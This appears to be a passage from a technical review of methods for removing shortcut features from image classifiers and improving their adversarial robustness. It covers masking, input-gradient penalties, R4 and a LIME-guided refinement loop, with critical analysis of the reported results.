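*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to the real scientific problem of telling healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. The network scored 99% on images that recorded many wavelengths of light, but its heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples largely by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers retrained the network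 using a penalty on its use of the background instead of counterexamples.

The corrected network's accuracy on the original test images fell to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background of the test images with the average colour of the training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the original scored 50%, which is chance level for two classes. With ordinary colour photographs, no setting they tried made the network ignore the background completely.

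### Randomising compared with blanking

A short calculation shows why random content does more than a blank. Suppose a linear model's prediction error is $r$ when feature $j$ is 0. Now replace the feature with a random number $\xi$ that has mean 0 and variance $s^2$ and is unrelated to everything else. The average squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - w_j\,\xi)^2\big] = r^2 + w_j^2 s^2$$

With a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the second term is about 0.02. Training can remove this term only by reducing $w_j$ to 0, so randomising a feature penalises the model for using it. When the feature is blank, the error is $r^2$ for any weight.

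Schramowski and colleagues make the argument geometrically for linear classifiers. Two counterexamples on the edge of the margin must have the same score even though they differ only in the irrelevant feature, so that feature's weight must be 0. Keeping the original photograph in the training set alongside a blanked copy would have a similar effect, because the network would have to classify the photograph the same way with and without the grass. If the masked copy replaces the original, training no longer includes this comparison.

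Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) directly compared refilling masked patches with leaving them out on photographs, and found that refilling worked better (*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*). They adapted CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, to ImageNet. On masked images, they trained the adapted network to reproduce the original model's internal features instead of predicting the label. They used a heat map to identify which patches belonged to the object. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of images unlike the training data, such as sketches and objects in unusual settings.

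| Patches masked | Left out | Filled from one other image | Filled from several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 51.1% | 52.6% | 51.1% |
| Object | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Random | 51.2% | 52.7% | 51.9% |

The same training without masks gave 51.3%, so leaving out the background brought no gain. Filling the background from another image added 1.3 points, but filling random patches the same way added 1.4, so in this experiment choosing the background by attribution was no better than choosing patches at random. Xiao and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their results apply to shortcuts but not to robust accuracy.

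Randomising depends on finding the whole shortcut, and masking probably does too. If LIME flags only half of the grass, the network can still use the other half to predict "dog". Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the clothing experiment with a different network. Corrections that covered the whole patch raised test accuracy by 29.4 points, but corrections that covered only part of it raised accuracy by 3.4. Counterexamples brought no gain on real photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured stickers (87.5% with counterexamples, 88.4% without).

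*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes weakening shortcut regions in the network's last feature maps at test time, rather than changing the image's pixels.

### Three masks based on Grad-CAM

None of these studies measured whether masking protects a network from attack. Wang, Uddin and colleagues measured this in a 2025 paper, using masks without adversarial training. Their masks came from Grad-CAM, which finds important regions using the network's internal activations and gradients instead of hiding parts of the image.

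The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps. Each grid $A^k$ records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first asks how much the score $y^c$ for class $c$ would rise if grid $k$ became stronger, averaged over the grid's $Z$ cells. It then adds up the grids with these averages as weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

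Rescaling $H$ to run from 0 to 1 and stretching it to the size of the image gives a heat map. The small network in this study halves the image's width and height twice, so the map is coarse, with each cell covering about 4 by 4 pixels.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues built three masks from such maps:

- The *binary mask* keeps the pixels where the ResNet-50's heat map exceeds 80% of its own average, and blackens the rest. So $M = 1$ where $H > 0.8\,\mathrm{mean}(H)$, $M = 0$ elsewhere, and the new image is $x \odot M$.
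- The *blurred mask* keeps the same kind of region sharp and blurs the rest, giving $x \odot M + \mathrm{blur}(x) \odot (1-M)$.
- The *difference mask* darkens regions that the small network uses more than the ResNet-50 does. It takes $D = \max(0,\, H_{\mathrm{base}} - H_{\mathrm{ref}})$, rescales it, and multiplies the image by $1 - D$.

The binary mask keeps whatever the reference model scores highly, whereas the LIME rule, as printed, removes whatever the model under repair scores highly. The difference mask is closer to the LIME method's comparison of two networks. But if the rescaling stretches every map to run from 0 to 1, the point of greatest disagreement becomes completely black even when the two networks almost agree.

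### Robust accuracy with masks alone

The small network had six convolutional layers. Wang, Uddin and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10-C, then retrained a copy on each masked version of each dataset. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Budget | FGSM, no mask | FGSM, difference mask | PGD, no mask | PGD, difference mask | PGD, blurred mask |
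|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.26% | 30.37% | 8.91% | 8.26% | 10.06% |
| 0.02 | 11.80% | 11.91% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.17% |
| 0.03 | 7.34% | 8.51% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.91% |
| 0.04 | 7.06% | 7.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.31% |
| 0.05 | 7.94% | 8.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.31% |
| 0.06 | 8.23% | 8.91% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.00% |
| 0.07 | 8.60% | 9.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.46% |
| 0.08 | 8.89% | 10.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.97% |
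| 0.09 | 9.03% | 9.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.29% |
| 0.10 | 9.56% | 10.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.89% |

The ten figures in the last column average 10.04%, and random guessing would score 10%, though Wang, Uddin and colleagues present the column as a significant improvement. On CIFAR-100, the blurred-mask network scored between 0.74% and 1.20% under PGD, where guessing would score 1%. On CIFAR-10-C, it scored about 9% at every budget, below the unmasked network's 12.66% at the smallest budget.

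The lack of any trend is also suspicious. An attacker with a budget of 0.10 can do everything an attacker with 0.01 can do and more, so a network with some real robustness should lose accuracy as the budget grows. We would expect a flat 10% if the predictions were unrelated to the labels, either because the attack destroyed all useful information or because the evaluation was faulty. Running the same test code with a budget of zero would help distinguish these two explanations, but the paper has no table of clean accuracy.

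The difference mask's gain under FGSM is small. Nearly all the percentages in the paper's tables are multiples of 1/3,500, which suggests that the attacks used 3,500 test images. With a sample of that size, the gain of 2.1 points at a budget of 0.01 is only about twice its standard error, and it comes from a single pair of networks. At budgets of 0.03 and above, both networks' accuracy is close to chance or below it. Accuracy also rises slightly between 0.04 and 0.10, even though the larger budget allows a stronger attack, so FGSM's single step is probably overshooting. The difference mask gave no useful gain under PGD.

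The paper shows the binary mask's results only as bar charts. According to Wang, Uddin and colleagues, the mask helped against FGSM at every perturbation budget but against PGD only at 0.01 and 0.02. It also seems to have reduced clean accuracy the most. During training on CIFAR-10, the binary-mask network's accuracy stayed between roughly 70% and 80%, while the blurred-mask network's rose from about 86% to 96%.

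### What an attacker can still change

These results are unsurprising, because the attacker can still change most of the pixels after masking. With a budget of 0.03 per pixel value, an attacker can change a linear score over 3,072 values by about $92a$, where $a$ is the average absolute weight. Blanking a fifth of the image at test time reduces this to about $74a$, but it also removes evidence that contributed to the score. If the remaining weights are raised by a quarter to restore the original score, the attacker can again change it by about $92a$.

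If the test images are not masked, the attacker can also change the flagged regions. The network may still respond to those regions, because training on images with them blanked out did not train it to ignore them. Masking could improve robustness more within adversarial training, where some later methods remove backgrounds, because the attacks used in training reduce the remaining weights.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues masked their test images, so their results also depend on the order of masking and attack, which they don't specify. There are at least three possibilities:

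- The attack comes after the mask. The attacker can then change every pixel, including the blackened ones, and the mask removes none of the perturbation.
- The attack comes first, and the mask comes from the clean image. The mask then erases part of the perturbation, but a real defender has only the attacked image and couldn't compute this mask.
- The attack comes first, and the mask comes from the attacked image. This is realistic, but the attacker can now try to change the mask as well as the prediction.

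In the third case, ordinary PGD may be misleadingly weak. A binary mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction for changing the mask. This could cause *gradient masking*, where a network looks robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. A fair test would let the attacker recompute the mask at every step and use a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients.

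## Penalising sensitivity to the flagged features

The sensitivity penalty in LIME-guided refinement adds a term to the loss that grows when the output responds strongly to flagged pixels. It directly penalises the network's reliance on a feature such as grass, whereas blanking the grass in a training image leaves that reliance unchanged. Of the two older forms of this penalty, one applies only to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant, to remove shortcuts, and the other applies to every pixel equally, to resist attacks.

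### What an input gradient measures

The input gradient $g_j = \partial f/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which an output changes as pixel value $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

If three pixel values have gradients of 2, −1 and 0.1, an attacker who can change each pixel value by 0.03 can increase the output by 0.03 times the sum of the gradients' absolute values, or 0.093. If training reduced the first gradient to zero, the same attacker could increase the output by only 0.033.

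In a linear model, the gradient with respect to pixel $j$ is the weight $w_j$. A penalty of $\lambda w_j^2$ pulls the weight towards zero at every training step, whatever the pixel's value. Random content in pixel $j$ adds the same term to the average squared error, with the variance in place of $\lambda$. Penalising a linear model's gradient therefore has the same effect as randomising the feature.

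### Putting a gradient in the loss

Training on such a loss means differentiating twice, first with respect to the pixels to get the gradient, and then with respect to the weights to find out how to shrink it. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the technique in 1992 as *double backpropagation*. Take a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\,h(wx)$, where $h$ is the activation function. Its input gradient is $v w\,h'(wx)$, and the derivative of the squared gradient with respect to $w$ is

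$$2v^2 w\,h'(wx)^2 + 2v^2 w^2 x\,h'(wx)\,h''(wx)$$

The second term contains $h''$, the curvature of the activation function. ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. With ReLU, the second term therefore disappears, and training doesn't account for how a change in the weights would move an input across the kink.

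Training with double backpropagation takes longer than ordinary training but less time than adversarial training with several attack steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured 0.75 seconds per batch for ordinary training, 1.85 with a gradient penalty and 2.94 for adversarial training with three-step PGD. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided the second differentiation by using finite differences, which estimate a gradient from the change in the loss between nearby points. They trained robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

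### Penalising regions that a person has marked

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a gradient penalty to remove known shortcuts. Let $A_j = 1$ for pixels that a person marks as irrelevant and $A_j = 0$ for the rest. Apart from a small penalty on the weights, their loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_j \left(A_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \sum_k \log p_k(x)\right)^2$$

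They did not try to enlarge the gradients in relevant regions, because a good model can have small gradients there and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked regions, since people may mark regions imprecisely. Under a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked region if it is useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

A small example suggests why the sum of log probabilities worked best in their tests. Let $s$ be the strength of a grass signal, from 0 to 1, and suppose a two-class network gives "dog" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10s})$. The probability is 0.99995 with the grass fully visible and 0.5 with it hidden, so the network depends entirely on the grass. Yet the gradient of the probability at $s = 1$ is only 0.00045, because the probability has levelled off near 1. The gradient of the summed log probabilities there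 is about −10, so the penalty still reflects the dependence.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey 4-by-4 patch in a random corner. The patch's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% on test digits without patches. When the patches were marked, the penalty restored test accuracy to the same level as without patches.

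Choosing the penalty strength $\lambda$ takes some care because validation images usually contain the same shortcut, so accuracy on them can't show whether the network has stopped using it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

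Ross and colleagues also tried training without an expert's guidance. After training a network, they marked every pixel whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest one, trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks had begun to use the patches again. On newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from one repetition to the next. They therefore presented the procedure as a way to generate several different networks for an expert to choose from. LIME-guided refinement also penalises features because the current network relies on them, but it uses only a reference model in place of the expert.

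Gradients suit this purpose better than LIME scores because they are much faster to compute. On a laptop, one LIME explanation of a Decoy MNIST image took 1.54 seconds and one gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Explaining 50,000 training images once would therefore take about 21 hours with LIME and about two seconds with gradients. Using LIME scores in the loss itself would require new explanations at every training step, so it is more practical to use LIME to choose the pixels and then penalise the gradients at those pixels.

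### Penalising every pixel

If every pixel is marked, the penalty no longer expresses any view about which regions matter. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this uniform version as a defence, using the gradient of the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

They compared the penalty with FGSM adversarial training on two datasets of handwritten or printed characters and one of house numbers. They tested each network on FGSM examples made to fool it and on examples made to fool the other networks. Against examples made for other networks, the penalised networks generally did best at perturbation budgets above 0.3, while adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at lower ones. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.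 On the house numbers, networks trained with both defences resisted such attacks better than networks trained with only one.

Those experiments would not count as strong evidence of robustness today, because adversarial examples made for another network are often weaker than those made for the network under test, and FGSM takes only one step. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that examples made for penalised networks looked more like the attacker's target class. In a pilot study with 11 people, participants read 16.4% of the digits altered to fool a penalised network as the attacker's target, compared with 2.0% of those altered to fool an ordinary network. Results like this one, which Wang and colleagues cite as a precedent, contributed to the idea that sensible gradients and robustness are linked.

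### Uniform penalties against stronger attacks

For years, gradient penalties seemed clearly inferior to adversarial training on large photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that much of the gap came from the activation function. Their penalty follows from the same linear approximation as FGSM:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

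The right-hand side estimates the loss after the worst attack without running an attack. Their training loss was this estimate with weights of 0.8 and 1.2, apart from a rescaling of the pixel values. They trained a Swin Transformer, a network with smooth activation functions, on ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
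|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Uniform gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty recovered more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, although training used no attacked images. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks, doubling the number of steps in most attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points, and robust accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.

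On ResNet-50, the penalised network's performance depended heavily on the activation function. With ReLU, it had 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% robust accuracy at 4/255. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function, raised these to 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 59.34% and 32.64% of an adversarially trained network with GeLU. Adversarial training worked almost equally well with either function. Residual networks such as the ResNet-18 in LIME-guided refinement normally use ReLU, so they might be difficult to train with a strong gradient penalty.

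Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the penalised network had a robust accuracy of 39.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.74% against 69.81%, but 69.81% is unusually low for adversarial training. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 84.07% at the same budget, so the penalty's apparent advantage may come from a weak baseline.

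*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the input gradient with a different description of how the network responds to its inputs. With standard settings, the method improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%.

### Making the gradients look sensible

Another experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is directly relevant to the hypothesis that sensible attributions produce robustness. In robust networks, steep gradients tend to lie along the edges of objects. The researchers trained a network to align its gradients with the edges in each image, without explicitly penalising the size of the gradients. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.02%, compared with zero for ordinary training.

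This supports the hypothesis, but only to a point. The edge-trained network's gradient map matched the edges slightly better than the adversarially trained network's did (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56), yet its robust accuracy was 21 points lower. A sensible-looking map is therefore a poor guide to a network's robustness.

Most heat maps show the absolute size of the gradient and discard its sign. When the researchers tried a variant that aligned these absolute values with the edges, the two matched after training but the network did not become robust. Training had made the gradient flip sign rapidly between neighbouring pixels, a weakness that an attacker can exploit but that these heat maps don't show.

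### The penalty in LIME-guided refinement

Wang and colleagues penalise only the set of flagged features $F$, as Ross and colleagues did with marked pixels, but thresholds choose the pixels instead of a person:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{j \in F} \left\| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j} \right\|^2$$

The full training loss adds this term, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the ordinary and adversarial losses. The formula differs from that of Ross and colleagues in two ways that could matter.

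It uses the gradient of the output $f$ instead of the summed log probabilities. If $f$ is a probability, as it is in the paper's cross-entropy loss, the penalty can be tiny even when the network depends strongly on a feature. In the earlier example, hiding the grass cuts the probability from 0.99995 to 0.5, so LIME would give the grass a high score and flag it, but the penalty on it would be less than a millionth, too small to have much effect on training. This problem doesn't arise if $f$ is a logit.

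The formula also averages over the flagged features rather than summing over them. Suppose 100 flagged pixels each have a gradient of 2, so the penalty is 4. If a looser threshold adds 100 more pixels with gradients near zero, the penalty falls to 2, although the network hasn't changed. Flagging more pixels weakens the penalty on each one, so $\lambda$ can't be set independently of the thresholds.

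A steep gradient is one of the three reasons for flagging a feature. For pixels flagged for this reason, the method is effectively a gradient penalty that applies only to gradients above a cutoff, and it doesn't need LIME. Such a penalty might well improve robustness, since a uniform gradient penalty does. Crediting LIME with the gain would require comparing the method with a uniform penalty of similar strength, or with the same penalty on an equal number of random pixels.

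The effect of a selective penalty is also limited by how much of the total gradient the flagged pixels hold. In the public ImageNet models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared, the absolute gradients of the loss over a whole image added up to about 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37 for an adversarially trained one. Flattening only the flagged pixels could match that hundredfold reduction only if they held about 99% of the total gradient. If they held a fifth, removing their gradients completely would make a small attack only 20% less effective.

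The penalty would probably also lower the gradients of unflagged pixels, because a convolutional network uses the same weights across the whole image. But this would happen to some extent whichever pixels the method flagged.

### Small at one point and large nearby

All of these penalties measure the gradient at the training images only. A network can have a zero gradient there and still depend heavily on the penalised feature. Suppose its output depends on the grass signal $s$ as

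$$f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3, \qquad f'(s) = 6s(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 0 or 1 in every training image, the gradient is zero in all of them, so the penalty is zero. But the output still rises from 0 to 1 as grass appears, and the gradient reaches 1.5 halfway.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced this behaviour in a real but tiny network with two inputs. Penalising the gradient with respect to the second input, which was irrelevant, made the decision boundary almost vertical at every training point, but the boundary still curved between the points. A strong general penalty on the weights straightened it, but such a penalty also makes the network less responsive to relevant features. They also proved, for a family of smooth random functions, that zero gradients at the training points don't prevent the output from changing with the irrelevant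 feature unless the function is very smooth overall.

The same weakness affects robustness to small attacks, though less dramatically. If the loss gradient has size $G$ at the image and changes at a rate of at most $C$ nearby, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most

$$G\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}C\varepsilon^2$$

Finlay and Oberman derive guarantees of this kind, which need both a small gradient and a limit on how fast it changes. A penalty at the image directly controls only $G$. On ImageNet, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had nearly identical gradients at clean images, but the penalised network's gradient grew faster along the direction of an attack. This may explain much of its five-point disadvantage. Adversarial training uses the loss at points away from the image, so it also affects $C$. Mehrpanah and colleagues found it particularly effective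 at stabilising gradient attributions on CIFAR-10.

The LIME method may have a more basic version of the problem, because its algorithm masks the flagged features before applying the penalty. If the software measures gradients on the masked images, it measures the response to grass at a pixel value of 0, which may be a poor guide to the response at 0.6, the value of real grass.

### Attacking the marked region during training

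Heo and colleagues' remedy is to search the marked region for a perturbation that raises the loss, and to train on it:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa} L(\theta,\, x + A \odot \delta,\, y)$$

This is adversarial training with perturbations restricted to irrelevant pixels. The limit $\kappa$ can be much larger than an ordinary attack budget, because even a large change to an irrelevant region should not affect the answer. Heo and colleagues approximated the maximum with random noise, PGD, or *interval bound propagation*.

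Interval bound propagation passes ranges of values through every layer of a network to calculate a range that must contain every possible output. For example, if a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Training then improves the worst case within the output range. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend the technique only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

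The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the group of test images the network handles worst. A network that relies on a shortcut usually fails badly on some group even if its average accuracy is good. The table covers a version of Decoy-MNIST in which the misleading cue fills half the image, Schramowski and colleagues' images of sugar beet leaves, and ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs in which many of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them.

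| Training | Decoy-MNIST, half-image cue | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise in the marked region | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD in the marked region | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| PGD and gradient penalty together | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Adding random noise to the irrelevant region works poorly when the region is large, because a network can average the noise away. Suppose $D$ irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 0.1. According to Heo and colleagues, a linear model trained with noise on the irrelevant inputs gives the relevant one a weight of $10/(D+10)$, which is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs and about 0.01 for a thousand.

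Combining PGD with the gradient penalty seems to help so much on Decoy-MNIST because each method has a weakness. Heo and colleagues compared the gradients of a network trained with the penalty and one trained with interval bounds. The penalty shrank the gradient on the misleading half to 0.0023, but it also shrank the gradient on the digit half, so the ratio of misleading to digit gradient was still 0.26. Interval training left a much larger gradient of 6.7 on the misleading half but a better ratio of 0.05.

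So a penalty on selected pixels can reduce the model's sensitivity to the whole image. This is a drawback when removing shortcuts, but it would help against an attacker who can change every pixel. The penalty in LIME-guided refinement could therefore improve robustness even if LIME flagged the wrong features.

### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it at the worst point in a neighbourhood. They call their method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons":

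$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| A \odot \nabla_x f(x + A \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

The search changes only the marked pixels, and only the gradients with respect to those pixels count. In the example with $f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$, a search with radius 0.5 reaches the midpoint from either end and finds the gradient of 1.5 there, which a penalty at the training images would miss.

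If the gradient on the marked pixels never exceeds $G$ within the radius, changing those pixels by a distance $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $G\varepsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser limit by assuming that a bounded gradient also bounds the curvature. This isn't true in general, since $\sin(100s)/100$ has a gradient of at most 1 but a curvature of up to 100. Their conclusion still holds, because the simpler argument above doesn't depend on that assumption.

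Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so R4 comes in three versions:

- *Rand-R4* tries random changes to the marked pixels and keeps the worst result. It is easy to run but will usually underestimate the maximum.
- *Adv-R4* searches with PGD, aiming to change the gradient instead of the prediction. It also underestimates the maximum, and a network can overfit to the particular search.
- *Cert-R4* uses interval bounds on both the forward calculation of the output and the backward calculation of the gradient. It always overestimates the maximum, so a small value is a guarantee. The interval operations cost up to four times as much as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

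The printed formulas for these versions don't quite match the objective, because they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image rather than how large it is. If a network depends on the grass linearly, its gradient is the same everywhere, so this difference is zero and the shortcut would not be penalised. Anyone implementing R4 should follow the main objective.

### Results for R4

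Ghitu and colleagues compared the three versions with earlier methods on datasets including the original Decoy-MNIST, with its small corner patch, and Decoy DERM, which adds a similar coloured patch to skin images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.39% | 48.39% | 51.66% | 52.53% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 85.43% | 68.32% | 63.00% | 64.80% |
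| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.05% | 70.13% | 70.91% | 75.97% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.92% | 69.47% | 78.15% | 66.45% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.51% | 70.47% | 66.65% | 79.20% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.70% | 78.11% | 71.52% | 82.25% |

The certified version, Cert-R4, is clearly ahead on the two artificial datasets, but the results on real photographs are noisier. On ISIC, Cert-R4 is less than a point above the earlier combined method, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs. Rand-R4 had the best ISIC average, but on the plant images it was hardly better than the original penalty and had a standard deviation of 29 points.

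On Salient ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and measured relative core sensitivity, which is higher when a network responds more to noise in the object than to noise in irrelevant regions. The score was 48.48 for ordinary training, 51.56 with the original penalty, 62.43 with Rand-R4 and 68.51 with Adv-R4. They did not report Cert-R4 on this dataset. Adv-R4 had the same accuracy as ordinary training, 99.10%, while the original penalty lowered it to 95.53%. All the reported accuracies fit a test set of 112 images, in which case that drop is four images.

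Cert-R4 may also be hard to transfer to new networks. Its Decoy-MNIST result came from a network with a single hidden layer, and accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

### Missing and misplaced masks

LIME flags will be less accurate than a person's marks, so it matters how well these methods work with bad masks. On Decoy-MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues removed the masks from a growing share of the training images. Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left, whereas accuracy fell quickly with the original penalty and interval training.

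The comparison mixes two effects, because the researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, leaving the older methods with less of both. When weight decay stayed fixed, removing masks hardly affected any of the methods that used it. On Decoy-MNIST, the accuracy of these methods depended far more on the strength of weight decay than on how many images had masks. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay may have produced much of the earlier methods' success, or at least been essential to it. Any test of a LIME-guided penalty should therefore use the same weight decay in the comparison network.

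Wrong masks did more harm than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues enlarged, shrank, shifted or completely misplaced the masks for R4. Enlarging them was the most damaging, because the penalty then covered part of the object. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, especially when they were large, but shrunken masks had little effect. For LIME-guided refinement, this suggests that flagging the dog's head along with the grass, as the printed flagging rule does, is a worse error than missing some of the grass.

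### Robustness outside the mask

The accuracies reported for R4 and for Heo and colleagues' methods measure whether a network ignores a region already known to be irrelevant. They don't measure robust accuracy, where the attacker can change the whole image. A network that completely ignores the corner patch in Decoy-MNIST can still misclassify a 3 as an 8 after tiny changes to the digit.

R4 leaves the gradients on the object unpenalised so that the network can learn from it. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the gradient could vary in each part of the image, using the average gap between its guaranteed upper and lower limits. On Decoy-MNIST, the gap in the patch was 0.93 for Cert-R4 and 4.35 for the original penalty. In the rest of the image, which contains the digit, it was 39.4 for Cert-R4 and 7.7 for the original penalty. Among the other datasets, Cert-R4 had the larger gap in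 both parts of the image on ISIC, and the smaller gap in both parts on the plant images and Decoy DERM. These are limits on gradients, so only an attack on the whole image could show whether the network that best ignores the patch is also easier to fool.

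## The combined training loop and its claimed robustness bound

LIME-guided refinement combines masks and penalties with training on FGSM examples, in which the attacker can change every pixel, and then repeats the whole procedure. Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that an attacker needs a perturbation of at least a certain size to fool the refined network.

### One round of training

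The 2026 version of the loop has six steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way.
2. Run LIME on the training images and measure the network's gradients.
3. Flag every feature that crosses one of the thresholds.
4. Mask the flagged features in the training images.
5. Retrain the network on a loss with three terms.
6. Go back to step 2 with the retrained network, unless it meets the stopping rule.

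With $F$ for the set of flagged features, the loss in step 5 is

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{adv}}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{|F|} \sum_{j \in F} \left\| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j} \right\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, the second is the loss on the FGSM version of the image, and the third is the sensitivity penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero and nothing is masked, the loop becomes plain FGSM adversarial training on clean and attacked images.

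The weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ determine which term matters most. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 on the attacked one, and the average squared gradient over the flagged features is 0.5. The clean loss is then 0.11, the adversarial loss is 1.20 and the penalty before weighting is 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the adversarial term makes up nearly 90% of the total loss if $\lambda = 0.1$, but the penalty makes up about 80% if $\lambda = 10$. Neither paper gives values for $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or the training budget, so we can't tell which kind of training the reported networks mostly received.

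It's also unclear which components Nayyem and colleagues used together. They list the refinement step as masking, the penalty "or" adversarial training, but their final loss includes both the penalty and adversarial training.

The papers also do not specify whether FGSM starts from the masked image or the original. If it starts from the masked image, the network learns to resist small changes to the black patches that replaced the grass, which may not help with real grass. If it starts from the original, the attacked images still contain the grass and are labeled "dog", so the network can learn the shortcut that the mask was supposed to remove.

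### Flags that change between rounds

Wang and colleagues' algorithm recomputes its flags every round, so a later round could undo an earlier one. In the dog photograph, the printed rule with a threshold of 0.25 first flags the head and the grass, so the network has to learn "dog" from the body. If the body's LIME score then rises to 0.6 while the other two fall to 0.1, the second round flags the body and uncovers the head and the grass. The third round could reverse this again. Keeping the old masks and adding new ones would prevent this oscillation, but the whole picture would be masked after two rounds.

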